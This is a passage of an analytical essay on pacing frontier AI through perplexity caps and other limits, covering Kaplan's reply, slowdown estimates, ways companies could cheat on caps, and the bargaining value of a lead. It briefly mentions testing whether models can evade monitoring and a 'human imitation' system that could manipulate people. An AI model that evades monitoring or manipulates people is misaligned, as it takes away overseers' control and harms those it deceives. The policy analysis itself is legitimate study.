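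Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

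| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. A limit on training compute might not do better, since Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores.

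Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a rival with 50 weeks of work left would need about 96 weeks. But a cap would give companies a reason to work harder on whatever it didn't cover, so the real delay could be much shorter.

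In Cohen's race, a perplexity cap would directly restrict the leader's method but not the rivals' reinforcement learning, because an imitator is trained to reduce prediction error. The leader could start from a permitted model and train it further on recordings of its volunteers, but a strict cap might cover that too. A badly designed cap could therefore add more to m than to r in the estimate.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still thought a cap would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party enforced it. To show how a company might cheat, they imagined a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

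Their larger worry was that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the cap kept them from using. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could abandon the agreement and very quickly catch up to where it would have been without the cap. So they would also limit research into better pretraining methods.

Kaplan suggested combining tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also wanted outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Amodei has proposed a law setting that delay at 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Other critics, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligent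 AI.

A combination like Kaplan's would suit Cohen's leader better than a perplexity cap because it targets the abilities that make a rival's system dangerous. But companies would take longer to agree on it, and the middle case allows 29 weeks for everything.

### What a lead is worth in a bargain

A lead lets a company slow down for a while without anyone else's agreement. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay of that length would use up more than half of a 10-week head start. It might persuade others that the leader is serious about safety, but a second delay as long would use up the rest of the lead.

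The leader is also a more believable advocate for limits than a company that is behind, because it has more to lose. How much it loses depends on the kind of limit. Under a fixed cap on progress, rivals catch up while the leader waits, so the leader loses its whole head start. A limit on the rate of progress would keep the companies in the same order, so the leader would prefer it and its rivals would resist it. The thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed are fixed caps, at least until companies qualify to pass them.

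Chinese developers might gain less from an American slowdown than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about seven months behind by release dates, or about nine if American companies' unreleased models are counted. America's sixteenfold advantage in compute alone should put them about 13 months behind, but they recover roughly half of that by training on American models' answers. They would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly or came out later. The analysis concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead in a slowdown, but probably not all of it.

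Amodei nevertheless rules out a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The nine months would also do little to help a cautious American company whose closest rival is another American company, because both would slow down under the same rules.

A very large lead can make a bargain harder to reach. Rivals who are nearly level may prefer to race, but those far behind may fear that the leader will use the agreement to make its position permanent. Sabotage also becomes more tempting to them. The leader would have to offer them something, such as a share of the benefits or the right to inspect the leader's work. Human imitations could do much of the inspecting, but only if the other side could inspect the imitations too.

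A successful bargain could lengthen the window far more than the lead that helped bring it about. In the middle case, the 10-week head start adds 10 weeks to the window. An agreement that held every rival back for a year would add 52, but only if the leader could keep training its human imitation during that year. If the agreement stopped everyone, the window would still be 29 weeks when the agreement ended. The leader would therefore want an exemption for its imitation, and would have to request it from rivals who knew the system could manipulate people.
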